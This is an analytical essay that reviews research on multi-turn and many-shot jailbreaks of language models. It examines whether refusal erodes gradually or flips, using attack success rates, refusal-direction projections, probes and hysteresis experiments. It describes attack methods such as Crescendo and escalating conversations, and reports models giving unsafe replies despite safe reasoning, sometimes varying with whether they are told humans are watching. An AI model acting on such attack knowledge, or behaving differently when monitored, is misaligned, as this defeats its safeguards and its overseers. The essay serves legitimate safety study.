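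More recent work applies a similar model to harmful requests. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested models that take both text and images. They assume a safe mode and a harmful mode, with examples shifting the odds between them. If w is the probability of the harmful mode given the context, then

p = p_s + (p_h − p_s) × w

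where p_s and p_h are the chances of a harmful reply in the safe and harmful modes. The switch therefore need not run from 0 to 1, since the safe mode may sometimes comply and the harmful mode may sometimes refuse.

In their text-only attacks, the average success rate rose smoothly with the number of harmful examples:

| Examples | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 19.3% | 21.5% |
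| 4 | 29.2% | 37.6% | 43.5% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |
| 12 | 46.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |

The rates are well above zero even with no examples, partly because the attackers had also altered the final request. The curves therefore provide little evidence about how a model that is almost certain to refuse begins to comply.

Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to some of their settings and predicted the success rates in others with a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. In their theory, examples are equally strong on average, but on all three models in the table, the first four examples raised the log-odds of success more than the next eight did. For GPT-5.4, the increases were 1.2 and 0.8. Evidence that grows with the square root of the number of examples fits this better. With b = −2.1 and g = 0.57, the belief-dynamics formula gives success rates of 28%, 38% and 47% for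 4, 8 and 12 examples. I would not read much into the match, because b and g come from the same data, and a mixture of easy and hard requests would also slow the rise in the average.

Harmless examples counteracted the harmful ones, as the theory predicts. With two harmful examples and six harmless ones, the success rate on GPT-5.4 was 12.2%, barely above the 10.8% with no examples.

They also spread the examples over several dialogue turns instead of one prompt. On Qwen3-VL-8B, text attacks succeeded 24% of the time with one example, 29% with two, 38% with four and 47% with eight. They conclude that the accumulated evidence matters and its placement does not. The results mostly support this, but spreading the examples out lowered success rates by 2 to 7 points across text, image and mixed attacks with four or eight examples. The attacker supplied the examples, whereas in an ordinary conversation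 the model's own replies would become part of the evidence.

Diminishing evidence could also explain the slowdown in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical prompt, the log-odds of an unsafe reply rose by 2.4 over the first five replies after the opening one, but by only 0.8 over the next 45. If each earlier reply counts as one example, setting a to about 0.88 reproduces both increases. But a formula with three adjustable numbers can easily fit three points, so this match does not rule out the other explanation, that some conversations turned unsafe early and others stayed safe.

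Two hypotheses may be too few. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* describes another arithmetic test in which the examples fitted several rules, and models split between 23 and 70 as the answer to 15 − 8. A model can likewise respond to a harmful request with a refusal, a warning, partial help or a full answer, and evidence against one of these need not always favour the same alternative.

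### The average may hide real jumps

So far, the probability of each behaviour has followed the weight of evidence for it, an approach statisticians call model averaging. A model could instead act only on whichever hypothesis is ahead, which is called model selection. When b is −6 and g is 1, averaging gives the slow climb from 14 to 67 examples. With the same evidence, selection gives a p of 0 up to the 35th example and 1 from the 37th.

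Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, argued for selection. They showed GPT-3.5 a series of coin flips that repeated a simple pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether the process behind it was random. After a few flips, the model was confident that the process was random, but as the series grew, it rapidly became confident of the opposite. This happened for nine patterns, at a different length for each.

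These experiments could follow p in a single growing context because they took next-word probabilities directly from the model. The curves therefore avoid the averaging over conversations that makes most refusal data hard to interpret. The switch was sharper in some cases than in others. When the task was to continue the series, one version of GPT-3.5 went from guessing to matching the pattern almost perfectly, while an older version improved more smoothly on longer patterns and never matched them as closely.

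A rapid switch is weaker evidence for selection than it seems, because an ideal learner that averages over hypotheses can also switch quickly. If the only two hypotheses are a fair coin and a fixed pattern, each flip that fits the pattern is twice as likely under the pattern as under the coin. Each such flip therefore adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds of the pattern, and about six of them raise its weight from 10% to 90%. The model in the later belief-dynamics paper, which shares its first author, Eric Bigelow, with the 2023 paper, also produces sudden-looking curves without any selection.

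Averaging may still hide jumps in the persona experiments, because each point in those fits pools 100 sequences of examples. Suppose every sequence followed a curve three times as steep as the one with a b of −6 and a g of 1, but the crossover varied from sequence to sequence, with about two thirds falling between 18 and 59 examples. The pooled curve would look almost the same as the original, gentler curve, and the fitted values of b and g would not describe any individual sequence.

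This would be easy to check for personas, because the model's scores give p for each sequence. Plotting the 100 curves separately would show whether each rises gently or jumps at its own crossover. For refusals of harmful requests, estimating p would require repeated sampling.

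## Across turns, does the internal refusal signal drift or jump?

Sampling many replies at every turn takes a lot of compute. Researchers who can read a model's activations can instead measure the refusal signal at each turn with a single pass through the model, because the same prefix produces the same activations every time, apart from hardware rounding. These measurements also follow one conversation instead of an average over many.

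The usual reading is a projection on the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues calculate a candidate direction at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's message. They keep the one that best removes refusals when erased and best causes them when added, and scale it to length 1. If r is that direction and x is the activation at some turn, the projection is

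s = r · x

which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. In Llama 3 8B, x has 4,096 entries and s is a single number. A high s means that the activation resembles those for harmful requests, and a low s means that it resembles those for harmless ones. This creates an ambiguity, because s can fall when the model becomes less inclined to refuse, but also when the latest message simply looks less harmful.

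### Nearly all of the fall comes at the first step

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, took this measurement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They began with a direct harmful request, then followed three turns of an attack. These are the projections at the model's final layer:

| Point of measurement | Projection | Share of the total fall |
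|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.35 | |
| Turn 1 | 0.13 | 94% |
| Turn 2 | 0.08 | 2% |
| Turn 3 | −0.008 | 4% |

Li and colleagues describe both a monotonic drift away from refusal and an abrupt transition. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since "monotonic" only means that each value is lower than the last. But the series falls by 94% in one step, which makes it a poor example of steady erosion.

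It is also a poor example of a model flipping mid-conversation, because the direct request is a separate prompt outside the conversation. Turn 1 replaces it with a milder version of the question and adds some framing. At most one exchange had taken place by the second reading, so accumulated context can explain very little of the drop from 2.35 to 0.13. A milder question should project lower on a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, even if the model would have refused the original question as firmly as before.

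*ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for getting models to offer constructive alternatives instead of flat refusals, provides a rough comparison in which the request stays the same. Its gate switches on when the activation at the last token points towards refusal. The gate switched on for 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and for 89.5% of the same requests sent after one harmless exchange on a related topic, so the extra turn barely changed the signal. However, a harmless exchange is much weaker pressure than an attack, and counting how often the gate switches on can miss changes in the signal's strength.

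Li and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and measured how much the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B fell. Removing the milder wording cut the rate by 11.6%, the opening framing by 17.8%, and the accumulated history by 25.5%. History therefore mattered more than either change to the opening, even though the projection had almost finished falling before much history existed. Either the final-layer projection mostly failed to capture what the later turns contributed, or the small remaining decline mattered more than its size suggests.

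Without any history, the attack became a series of separate single-turn attempts, and roughly seven in ten still succeeded, compared with 94% for the full method on the same benchmark. Much of the attack's success therefore did not depend on build-up.

Two rival attacks make the projection even harder to interpret, because they suggest that a model can comply while much of the refusal signal remains. On the same model, the strongest conversations from X-Teaming and ActorAttack kept projections well above zero. Yet in the main benchmark, X-Teaming succeeded on 85.5% of requests and ActorAttack on 79.0%, not far below the 89.0% for Li and colleagues' method.

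### A picture that cannot show distance

The claim of an abrupt transition rests partly on a two-dimensional plot of final-layer activations. Li and colleagues saw two phases in it, a long move from a "refusal region" to a "compliance region" and then small steps within the compliance region. Under the other attacks, the activations moved shorter distances and stayed near the boundary.

They drew the plot with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional data on a flat page. It is designed to keep close neighbours close, but not to preserve long distances. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could have come from data whose clusters are strongly separated or arbitrarily weakly separated. In one of its examples, the plot shows two obvious groups although all the original points are nearly the same distance apart.

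The long move in the t-SNE plot may be real, since the projections also suggest that something large changed at turn 1. But the length of a line on a t-SNE plot doesn't measure how far the activations moved. A simple check would be to measure the distance between consecutive activations in the original 4,096 dimensions.

Li and colleagues also offer as evidence for abruptness a token-by-token measure that peaks sharply at certain words in the opening message. They describe it in one place as the similarity between the prompt and the generated text, and in another as the information that activations carry about the outcome. On either description, it shows which words in a message are most closely tied to what the model does next. Such a peak could occur even in a conversation where p rises slowly over ten turns, so it is weak evidence about how fast p changes from turn to turn.

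### The order of the turns

The same paper's best evidence that conversations matter comes from behavioural experiments in which Li and colleagues kept the final request fixed, changed the conversation before it and measured how far the model complied.

Shuffling the earlier parts of the conversation substantially reduced compliance, averaged over three shuffles, even though the content was the same. Cutting each part to 30% or 50% of its length also reduced compliance, as did inserting a refusal at every position tested. The inserted refusal had the strongest effect when it came late or replaced the opening.

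These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest kind of accumulation, in which every earlier turn adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, because shuffling would then leave the total unchanged. The belief-dynamics formula from the previous section allows order to have some effect. Later examples add less, so moving a strong piece of evidence from the start to the end would change the total. But shuffling also makes a conversation less coherent. A message may refer to something that now comes after it, and the model may fail to comply because it can't work out what the user wants. Shuffling a harmless conversation in the same way, and checking whether the model still answers the last question properly, would show how much of the effect comes from confusion.

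Another result is harder to explain with a running total. Compliance was lower when the model saw the last two parts of the conversation than when it saw only the last one. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation acts as noise without the set-up. If so, a turn's effect depends on what came before it, and p can fall as well as rise as the context gets longer.

The inserted refusals fit the idea of evidence better, since each one is an example of the model refusing. But none of these tests can distinguish a drift from a jump, because they change the whole history at once and measure the result without tracking p or the projection from turn to turn.

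### The same reply with more context

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found another way to avoid the problem of changing text. They took the model's final, harmful reply from each of five successful conversations that used Crescendo, the escalating attack described earlier. They fed that reply back to the model with only the last exchange in context, then with the last two, and so on up to the full conversation, so the words they measured were identical each time.

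The researchers trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell harmful replies from benign ones from the model's activations, using 2,400 single-turn examples of each kind. The probes correctly labelled more than 99% of the tokens in unseen single-turn examples. The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text.

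With more of the conversation in context, the probes labelled fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful. In four of the five conversations, the share dropped sharply when the second-to-last exchange was added. It then tended to fall further as the remaining exchanges were added. With the whole conversation in context, the probes classified the replies as more benign than harmful.

The change is graded in that it usually continues over several added turns, but the steps are very unequal. Bullwinkel and colleagues add context backwards from the end of the conversation, so the big first step comes from the exchange just before the final one, not from a sudden change early in the attack. This suggests that recent context matters most, but it does not identify a moment when the model abandoned refusal.

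The step may also occur because the probe responds to whether the reply makes sense in context. The last message in such a conversation often refers to something earlier, so a long, detailed reply can look odd when the model sees only that message. With one more exchange included, the reply makes sense again. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that they can't tell how far their probes capture harmfulness and how far they capture other differences between the training examples and Crescendo conversations.

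Measuring the share of tokens above a threshold has the same weakness as the pass-or-fail scores discussed earlier. If most tokens score close to the probe's threshold, a small shift in the activations can relabel many of them at once.

Pasting the whole history into one user message gave nearly identical readings, so the division into turns made almost no difference. Blocking the influence of the model's earlier replies made the final reply look more harmful in some conversations and had little effect in others. The earlier replies therefore contribute to the change in some cases, as Salmani and Lewis suspected, but the user's messages seem to account for much of it.

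Husieva and Alvarez (2026) report a seemingly opposite result in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three kinds of attack, harmful conversations became easier to tell from benign ones as they went on, and the full history separated them better than the latest message alone. However, Husieva and Alvarez compared activations at the user's messages, while Bullwinkel and colleagues looked at the model's reply. Husieva and Alvarez also derived some of their directions from multi-turn attacks, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes only on single-turn examples.

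Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the trend occurs because later messages in an attack state the harmful aim more openly. They also measure separation across many conversations, in broad early, middle and late stages, so their measure can't show whether any one conversation changed suddenly.

They also built a second direction, as a stand-in for refusal, from the difference between successful and failed attacks. It was less consistent than the harmfulness direction and only weakly aligned with it. A model may therefore represent a conversation as harmful and still comply, and a monitor that tracks one of these signals may not track the other.

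### What happens inside when behaviour switches

If refusal flips abruptly, the activations should change little while a model keeps refusing and then change a lot in a single turn. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) report what looks like this pattern in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They gave three open models series of questions on related topics, recorded the activation at the first token of each answer, and compared consecutive turns.

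The average activations for refusing and for not refusing were 34 to 67 degrees apart, depending on the model and the set of questions. When a model refused twice in a row, or didn't refuse twice in a row, its activations rotated by at most 2% of that angle on average. When it switched from one to the other, in either direction, they rotated by 74% to 94% of it. Simhi and colleagues interpret the remaining 6% to 26% as a trace of the previous state.

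This is a large move in one turn, but measuring at the first token of the answer almost guarantees it, because that token usually shows whether the model has begun to refuse. Simhi and colleagues also had the models pick the most likely token every time. If the chance of refusing slipped from 51% to 49% between two turns, the model would switch from refusing to answering, and the activation at that first token could move most of the way across. Measuring just before the reply would give a better indication of p.

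The question also changed on every turn. Simhi and colleagues therefore compared cases where Llama 3.1 8B received the same question after a refusal and after an answer. They measure the previous turn's influence by adding the probability of refusing again after a refusal to the probability of answering again after an answer. The sum is 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. In the ordinary conversations it averaged 1.57 and 1.59 on the two sets of refusal questions. With the question held fixed, the sums for Llama work out at 1.17 and 1.05. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the choice of questions, but much of the apparent persistence seems to have come from neighbouring questions being alike.

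*The Assistant Axis* (2026) also reports drift, but in a different internal signal, which is how closely a model's activations match its default assistant character. It tracked this signal in harmless conversations of up to 15 turns with three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. On average, the signal drifted far during conversations about therapy or the nature of AI, and hardly at all during coding.

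The model's position seems to have more or less followed the latest message, and the average drifted because the messages did. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change since the previous reply. If the drift had come from each message pushing the model a little further, the content of a message should have predicted the change better than the position. The messages depended on the earlier conversation, so history could still matter indirectly.

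### A snap near turn 10

The most direct claim that models give way suddenly comes from an exploratory experiment in a student's blog post. The student tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 26 long dialogues. In 14 of them, the model had been told never to use contractions, and the other 12 were attempts to break its safety rules. The model eventually failed in 21 dialogues. The student classified 20 of these failures as sharp, and they came most often near turn 10.

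The result is more interesting because the student had expected gradual drift, but the data are too coarse to establish an abrupt flip, since the activations come only from turns 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. A change that took four turns would look the same as one that took a single turn if it fell between two readings. The estimate of "near turn 10" could also partly reflect which turns were sampled.

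A rule against contractions also leaves little room for partial failure. A single "don't" breaks it, so every first violation looks sudden, and that violation then stays in the prefix as an example of the forbidden style. Refusing a dangerous request is different because a model can give warnings or partial answers between full refusal and full compliance.

All 12 safety dialogues broke, leaving none that held for comparison. Any contrast between safe and unsafe states in those dialogues therefore has to compare earlier turns with later ones, and may partly reflect the length of the conversation. This also weakens the post's claim that both kinds of failure share one internal direction.

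The predictions of failure are less impressive than they sound. Two of the model's 80 layers predicted whether a dialogue would break with 85.7% accuracy, and readings at turn 5 managed 71.4%. Since every safety dialogue broke, these figures must come from the 14 contraction dialogues, where they match 12 and 10 correct predictions. Nine of the 14 broke, so always guessing "will break" would have been right nine times:

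| Prediction | Correct out of 14 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "will break" | 9 | 64.3% |
| Readings at turn 5 | 10 | 71.4% |
| Two selected layers | 12 | 85.7% |

The early warning therefore gets one more dialogue right than the trivial guess. Using two layers gets three more right, but a predictor with a 64% chance of being right on each dialogue would get at least 12 of 14 about once in 13 tries, and 80 layers can be paired in many ways.

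The student also looked for a rise in variance before the failures and found none. In many physical and biological systems, fluctuations grow near a tipping point because the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Six readings per dialogue, five turns apart, would probably miss such a rise, so its absence is weak evidence that refusal does not tip in this way. The student acknowledges the small sample and presents the findings as hypotheses to test.

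### From a projection to a probability

Even a perfect record of the projection at every turn would not settle whether refusal erodes or flips, because the outcome also depends on how strongly the projection affects p. Suppose the log-odds of compliance are

log-odds = k × (0.5 − s)

where k says how much one unit of projection is worth. Compliance becomes more likely than refusal once s falls below 0.5. Now let s fall by exactly 0.2 per turn:

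| Turn | Projection s | p when k = 4 | p when k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 12% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 23% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 40% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 60% | 98.2% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 77% | over 99.999% |
| 6 | 0.0 | 88% | over 99.999% |

The internal signal follows the same smooth line in both cases. Refusal erodes over the whole conversation with the smaller k, but with the larger k it flips between turns 3 and 4, when the signal crosses the 0.5 boundary.

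The same uncertainty applies to Li and colleagues' numbers. After turn 1, their projection fell by only about 0.14. This would add about half a unit to the log-odds if k were 4, which would hardly matter, but 5.5 units if k were 40, enough to take p from 6% to 94%. We therefore can't tell from the projections alone whether this last 6% of the total fall is irrelevant or decisive, but the large effect of removing the history is a reason not to dismiss it.

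Researchers could estimate k by adding known amounts of the refusal direction to the activations and sampling replies at each setting. They would have to repeat this at several turns, because the meaning of a direction may change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B the same yes-or-no questions after each turn of a conversation. At the start, one direction separated true answers from false ones. When the user told the model to answer everything with the opposite, the separation weakened after one turn and reversed over the next few, so false answers scored as "factual". A direction for ethics also reversed.

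Lampinen and colleagues then trained a version of the factuality direction that held up under this instruction. In longer role-play conversations, it stayed roughly stable for general science questions but still reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. Steering along a fixed direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They did not test refusal, but their results make it risky to assume that a projection of 0.1 means the same thing at turn 10 as at turn 1.

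Refusals also come in several kinds. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals are more similar to one another than to the directions for refusing requests the model is unable to fulfil. If a model switched from saying a request was harmful to saying it was unable to help, its projection on a safety direction might fall even though it was still refusing.

A projection can still help predict what a model will do next. In another experiment from *The Assistant Axis*, the first turn gave the model one of 275 roles and an unrelated question, and the second turn drew on the same 440 harmful questions for every role. The projection after the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful answers on the second. Differences between the questions can't explain this, since every role faced the same ones. But the projection accounts for only about 15% to 27%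 of the variation in harmful answers. For example, playing an angel and playing a demon moved the model about equally far from its usual character, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Researchers could apply the same approach to refusal across a whole attack by extending the experiment outlined earlier, which adds the same blunt request after every turn and samples the replies. At each turn, they would also read the projection once after the attacker's real message and once after the blunt request. If the signal jumped after the real messages but stayed level after the blunt request, the jump would come from the attacker's wording. If the readings after the blunt request drifted smoothly across turns while the replies went from nearly all refusals to nearly all compliance within one turn, a gradual internal change would have crossed a boundary.

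## Once a model has complied, does it go back to refusing?

If compliance simply rises steeply with pressure, the model should start refusing again once the pressure falls back to the level where refusals disappeared. If the model has instead switched between two stable states, it should keep complying even at pressures too low to have made it comply initially. The model's behavior up to the first compliance can be the same in both cases, so its later replies are the best evidence for distinguishing them.

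A language model could have two such states because it reads its own earlier replies. If it answers a harmful request, the answer stays in the prefix as an example of answering, much like the examples in a many-shot jailbreak. A refusal likewise becomes an example of refusing.

### When compliance feeds on itself

A very small model shows what this feedback could do. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a fit to any data:

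p = sigmoid(c + k × p)

The sigmoid converts log-odds to a probability. The outside pressure, c, is the log-odds of compliance when every earlier reply was a refusal. The pull of past compliance, k, is how much the log-odds would rise if every earlier reply had complied instead. The p on the right is the share of earlier replies that complied. A conversation settles when this share equals the chance that the next reply complies.

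Rearranging the formula gives the pressure that goes with each settled value, and differentiating shows how many settled values there can be:

c = log(p / (1 − p)) − k × p

dc/dp = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − k

The fraction 1 / (p(1 − p)) has a minimum of 4, at p = 50%. If k is below 4, c always rises with p, so each level of pressure has exactly one settled value. If k is above 4, c rises, falls and rises again, so some levels of pressure have three settled values.

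With k = 8 and c = −4, the three values are about 2%, 50% and 98%. The middle one is unstable. From 51%, p moves to 52%, then 54%, and continues to 98%, while from 49% it falls to 2%. The table follows p as the pressure slowly rises and then slowly falls:

| Pressure c | k = 8, pressure rising | k = 8, pressure falling | k = 2, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| −5 | 0.7% | 90% | 0.7% |
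| −4 | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| −3 | 10% | 99% | 5% |
| −2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 16% |
| −1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 84% |

When k is 8, refusal disappears once c rises above about −2.9 but returns only when c falls below about −5.1. Between those levels, whether the model refuses depends on its history, an effect called hysteresis. When k is 2, p follows the same path in both directions. It climbs from 16% to 84% over two units of pressure, compared with 3.4 without feedback, so weak feedback makes the curve steeper without creating a second stable state.

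Real replies are random draws, and chance matters most when the history is short. With k = 8 and c = −4, a model that happens to comply in its first reply has a compliance record of 100%, so the probability p that it complies next is 98%. If it instead happens to comply for the first time after nine refusals, its record is 10% and p is only 4%. If feedback is this strong, the first few replies should largely determine how a conversation goes.

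### How strong is the pull?

The most direct data on returning to refusal come from the question series of Simhi and colleagues. The three open models they tested refused about 90% of questions that came right after a refusal, and 30% to 33% of those that came right after an answer. On average, the models went back to refusing after about three answers in a row. If only the latest reply mattered, the difference in refusal rates between conversations where the model had just refused and those where it had just answered would shrink to about 6% of its original size within five turns.

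These rates give a rough value for k. The log-odds of answering were about −2.2 after a refusal and 0.7 after an answer, a difference of 2.9. But the difference fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones had unrelated topics. In their test on Llama 3.1 8B that held the question fixed, the difference works out to 0.7 on one set and 0.4 on the other.

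An earlier compliance can have a larger effect when an experimenter scripts it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues (2026) in which a scripted compliance raised GPT-5 mini's rate of not refusing from 32.7% to 65.8%, a pull of about 1.4.

All of these estimates are below 4, but they could easily be too low. They mostly reflect one earlier reply, whereas k describes a whole history of compliance. Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back also had an effect, though a much smaller one than the latest reply. Pooling easy and hard questions can also make the pull look weaker than it is for any single question. And their conversations contained no attacker who built on each concession. I take these estimates as modest evidence against two stable states in ordinary conversations, and as little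 evidence about what happens under a determined attack.

Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026), in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, report that a model can settle on an unsafe reply early and repeat it for the rest of the conversation, sometimes while still concluding in its chain of thought that it should refuse. They ran 450 conversations of 15 turns each, in which an attacking model pressed three small reasoning models for restricted information. Three judges labelled the chain of thought and the visible reply separately at every turn.

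The paper does not report how many conversations kept producing unsafe replies after the first one. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, safe reasoning accompanied an unsafe reply in up to 13.8% of turns, depending on what the system prompt said about monitoring. That figure could come from a few conversations with many such turns or from many conversations with one or two. The appendix also describes the same model oscillating between safe and unsafe behaviour when the system prompt said that humans were watching. The attacker kept pressing throughout, so even a long run of unsafe replies could be a response to constant pressure. Counting how often a safe reply follows an unsafe one in the data's 6,300 pairs of consecutive turns would answer much of the question without a new experiment.

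### Does an early refusal protect the model?

If refusal and compliance are both stable states, refusal should also persist. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this, from automated five-turn attacks on six models in seven languages. The attacks succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations. In the 29% of conversations that began with a refusal, the success rate was only 6.64%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 40.6% overall and 8.2% after an initial refusal. Singhania and colleagues suggest that an early refusal makes the attack harder because it stays in the context until the end.

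Part of this gap comes from how successes are counted. A conversation counts as a success if any of its five replies is unsafe, so one that opens with a refusal has only four replies left in which to succeed. In English, 23.6% of conversations had an unsafe first reply and 40.9% had at least one unsafe reply by the fifth, so more than half of the successes came at the first reply.

A fairer comparison would leave out those immediate failures. For the four larger models, the attack success rate was on average 80% higher after five turns than after one. If the same ratio held for all six models, about 30% of conversations would have failed on the first turn. Of the conversations that opened with a safe reply other than a refusal, roughly 55% would have failed later. That is still far above 6.64%, so the immediate failures explain only part of the difference.

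The requests probably explain much of the rest, since models tend to refuse the more blatant ones at the start and keep refusing them. Openings from a public benchmark, which were mostly direct questions, were refused 49% of the time and had the lowest eventual success rate. Openings that people wrote for the study were refused only 12% of the time. Because the success measure is cumulative, the study also can't show whether a model went back to refusing after giving an unsafe reply. *ADVERSA* can't show this either, because it stopped at the first jailbreak.

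*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* avoids the problem of harder requests by varying the earlier refusal experimentally. Its main test, in August 2026, used 60 requests for an opinion, each asking the model to name one real institution that deserved a particular criticism. The table gives the rates of compliance with these requests on their own, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, and after a much more extreme version, which the models usually refused:

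| Model | Asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After the extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
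| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Compared with asking directly, the extreme version made four Anthropic models more likely to comply and made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to be clear. If refusals simply reinforced themselves, all nine models should have become less compliant.

The results for the harmless question are just as hard to reconcile with the feedback model. Every model complied less after answering it, so an earlier helpful reply does not necessarily make the next one more likely. Every model also complied more after the extreme version than after the harmless question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance fell from 24.7% to 1.7% after the extreme version and to 0.7% after the harmless question, so the first drop may have come from having any earlier exchange at all rather than from the model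 repeating its own refusal.

Asking for less after a refusal is also a concession, which could itself make the smaller request look reasonable. After a refused request on an unrelated topic, which involves no concession, compliance rose by 16.8 percentage points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, compared with asking directly, and fell significantly on five other models. (The largest reported fall, 30.5 points on Haiku 4.5, is slightly more than the 29.8% it had to lose, so that comparison either uses a different baseline or contains an error.)

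These opinion requests are much milder than what an attacker usually wants. A smaller test on six models used prompts from public benchmarks that each model refused only some of the time. Most refused prompts in those benchmarks asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version of the request, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. This agrees better with the history tests by Li and colleagues, in which an inserted refusal reduced compliance.

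The paper's explanation is that a model continues the policy stated in its last reply. A model that has declined to present a ranking as fact can still offer an opinion under that policy, but if it has declined to write instructions, the policy also rules out a shorter set. If this is right, the effect of an earlier refusal depends on its content, and a single number like k is too crude to describe it.

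### False answers that survive a reset

The clearest measurements of hysteresis concern factual errors. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (September 2026), a simulated user pushes a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with increasing force, then tells the model to ignore the earlier pressure and answer factually. The paper defines the hysteresis gap as the difference between the wrong answer's probability after this reset and its probability with no pressure, both read directly from the model's scores.

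Some of the average probabilities of the wrong answer were:

| Model and benchmark | No pressure | Strong pressure | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 9.6% | 92.6% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 8.1% | 97.1% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 10.5% | 82.6% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU-Pro | 9.1% | 91.5% | 75.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B recovered almost completely on one benchmark but only partly on the other, so recovery depends on the question as well as the model. Across the 14 pairings of seven open models with two benchmarks, the reset restored normal behaviour in only two. A retraction by the user also worked in two, and asking the model to check its answer worked in three. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting the pressure worked in all 14.

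The success of deletion is almost guaranteed, because it leaves a prefix very close to the one in the no-pressure condition. The more informative test removed the pressure step by step in five pairs with large gaps, always keeping the reset instruction:

| Pressure left in the context | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All of it | 46.2 |
| Without the strongest message | 40.8 |
| Only the mildest message | 27.8 |
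| None | 0.1 |

The mildest message alone accounts for 60% of the full gap. This looks like evidence accumulating with diminishing returns, as in the belief-dynamics formula. If the model had two stable states, the gap should stay large as messages are removed and then collapse at some point, although averaging over many questions could smooth out collapses that happen at different points.

The effect the paper calls hysteresis may not involve feedback. The reset adds an instruction but leaves the user's false claims in the prefix, where they can still act as evidence, so c may still be high in the small model. The histories also contain the model's own wrong answers, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot separate their effect from that of the user's claims.

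The models could still return to the correct answers. Average accuracy was 36.8% after an ordinary reset, but 92.9% when the context also included trusted evidence for the correct answer, even though all the pressure remained. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on refusals.

### Drift that levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic account, in which models drift from their instructions up to a point, and the drift then fluctuates around that level instead of growing without limit. They measured drift as the difference between a model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. In one task, models had to keep rewriting a passage under fixed rules on length, tone and format while the user made conflicting requests. In another, models played customers with a goal.

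In the customer task, reminders of the original goal reduced the average drift of three open models by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's scores for staying on goal from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In one rewriting example, Llama-3.1-8B broke the word limit on turns 2 and 3, then returned to it when a reminder restated the rules at turn 4.

The evidence for a force that pulls drift back is weaker than it looks. Dongre and colleagues fit the change in drift, D, from one turn to the next as

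D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t

and take a negative b as the sign of a restoring force, with an equilibrium at −a / b. But suppose each turn's drift were a fresh random number around a fixed average, with no memory of the previous turn. A high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would come out at −1. Without reminders, the fitted values were −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for Llama-3.1-70B and −1.43 for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two are almost exactly what memoryless noise would give.

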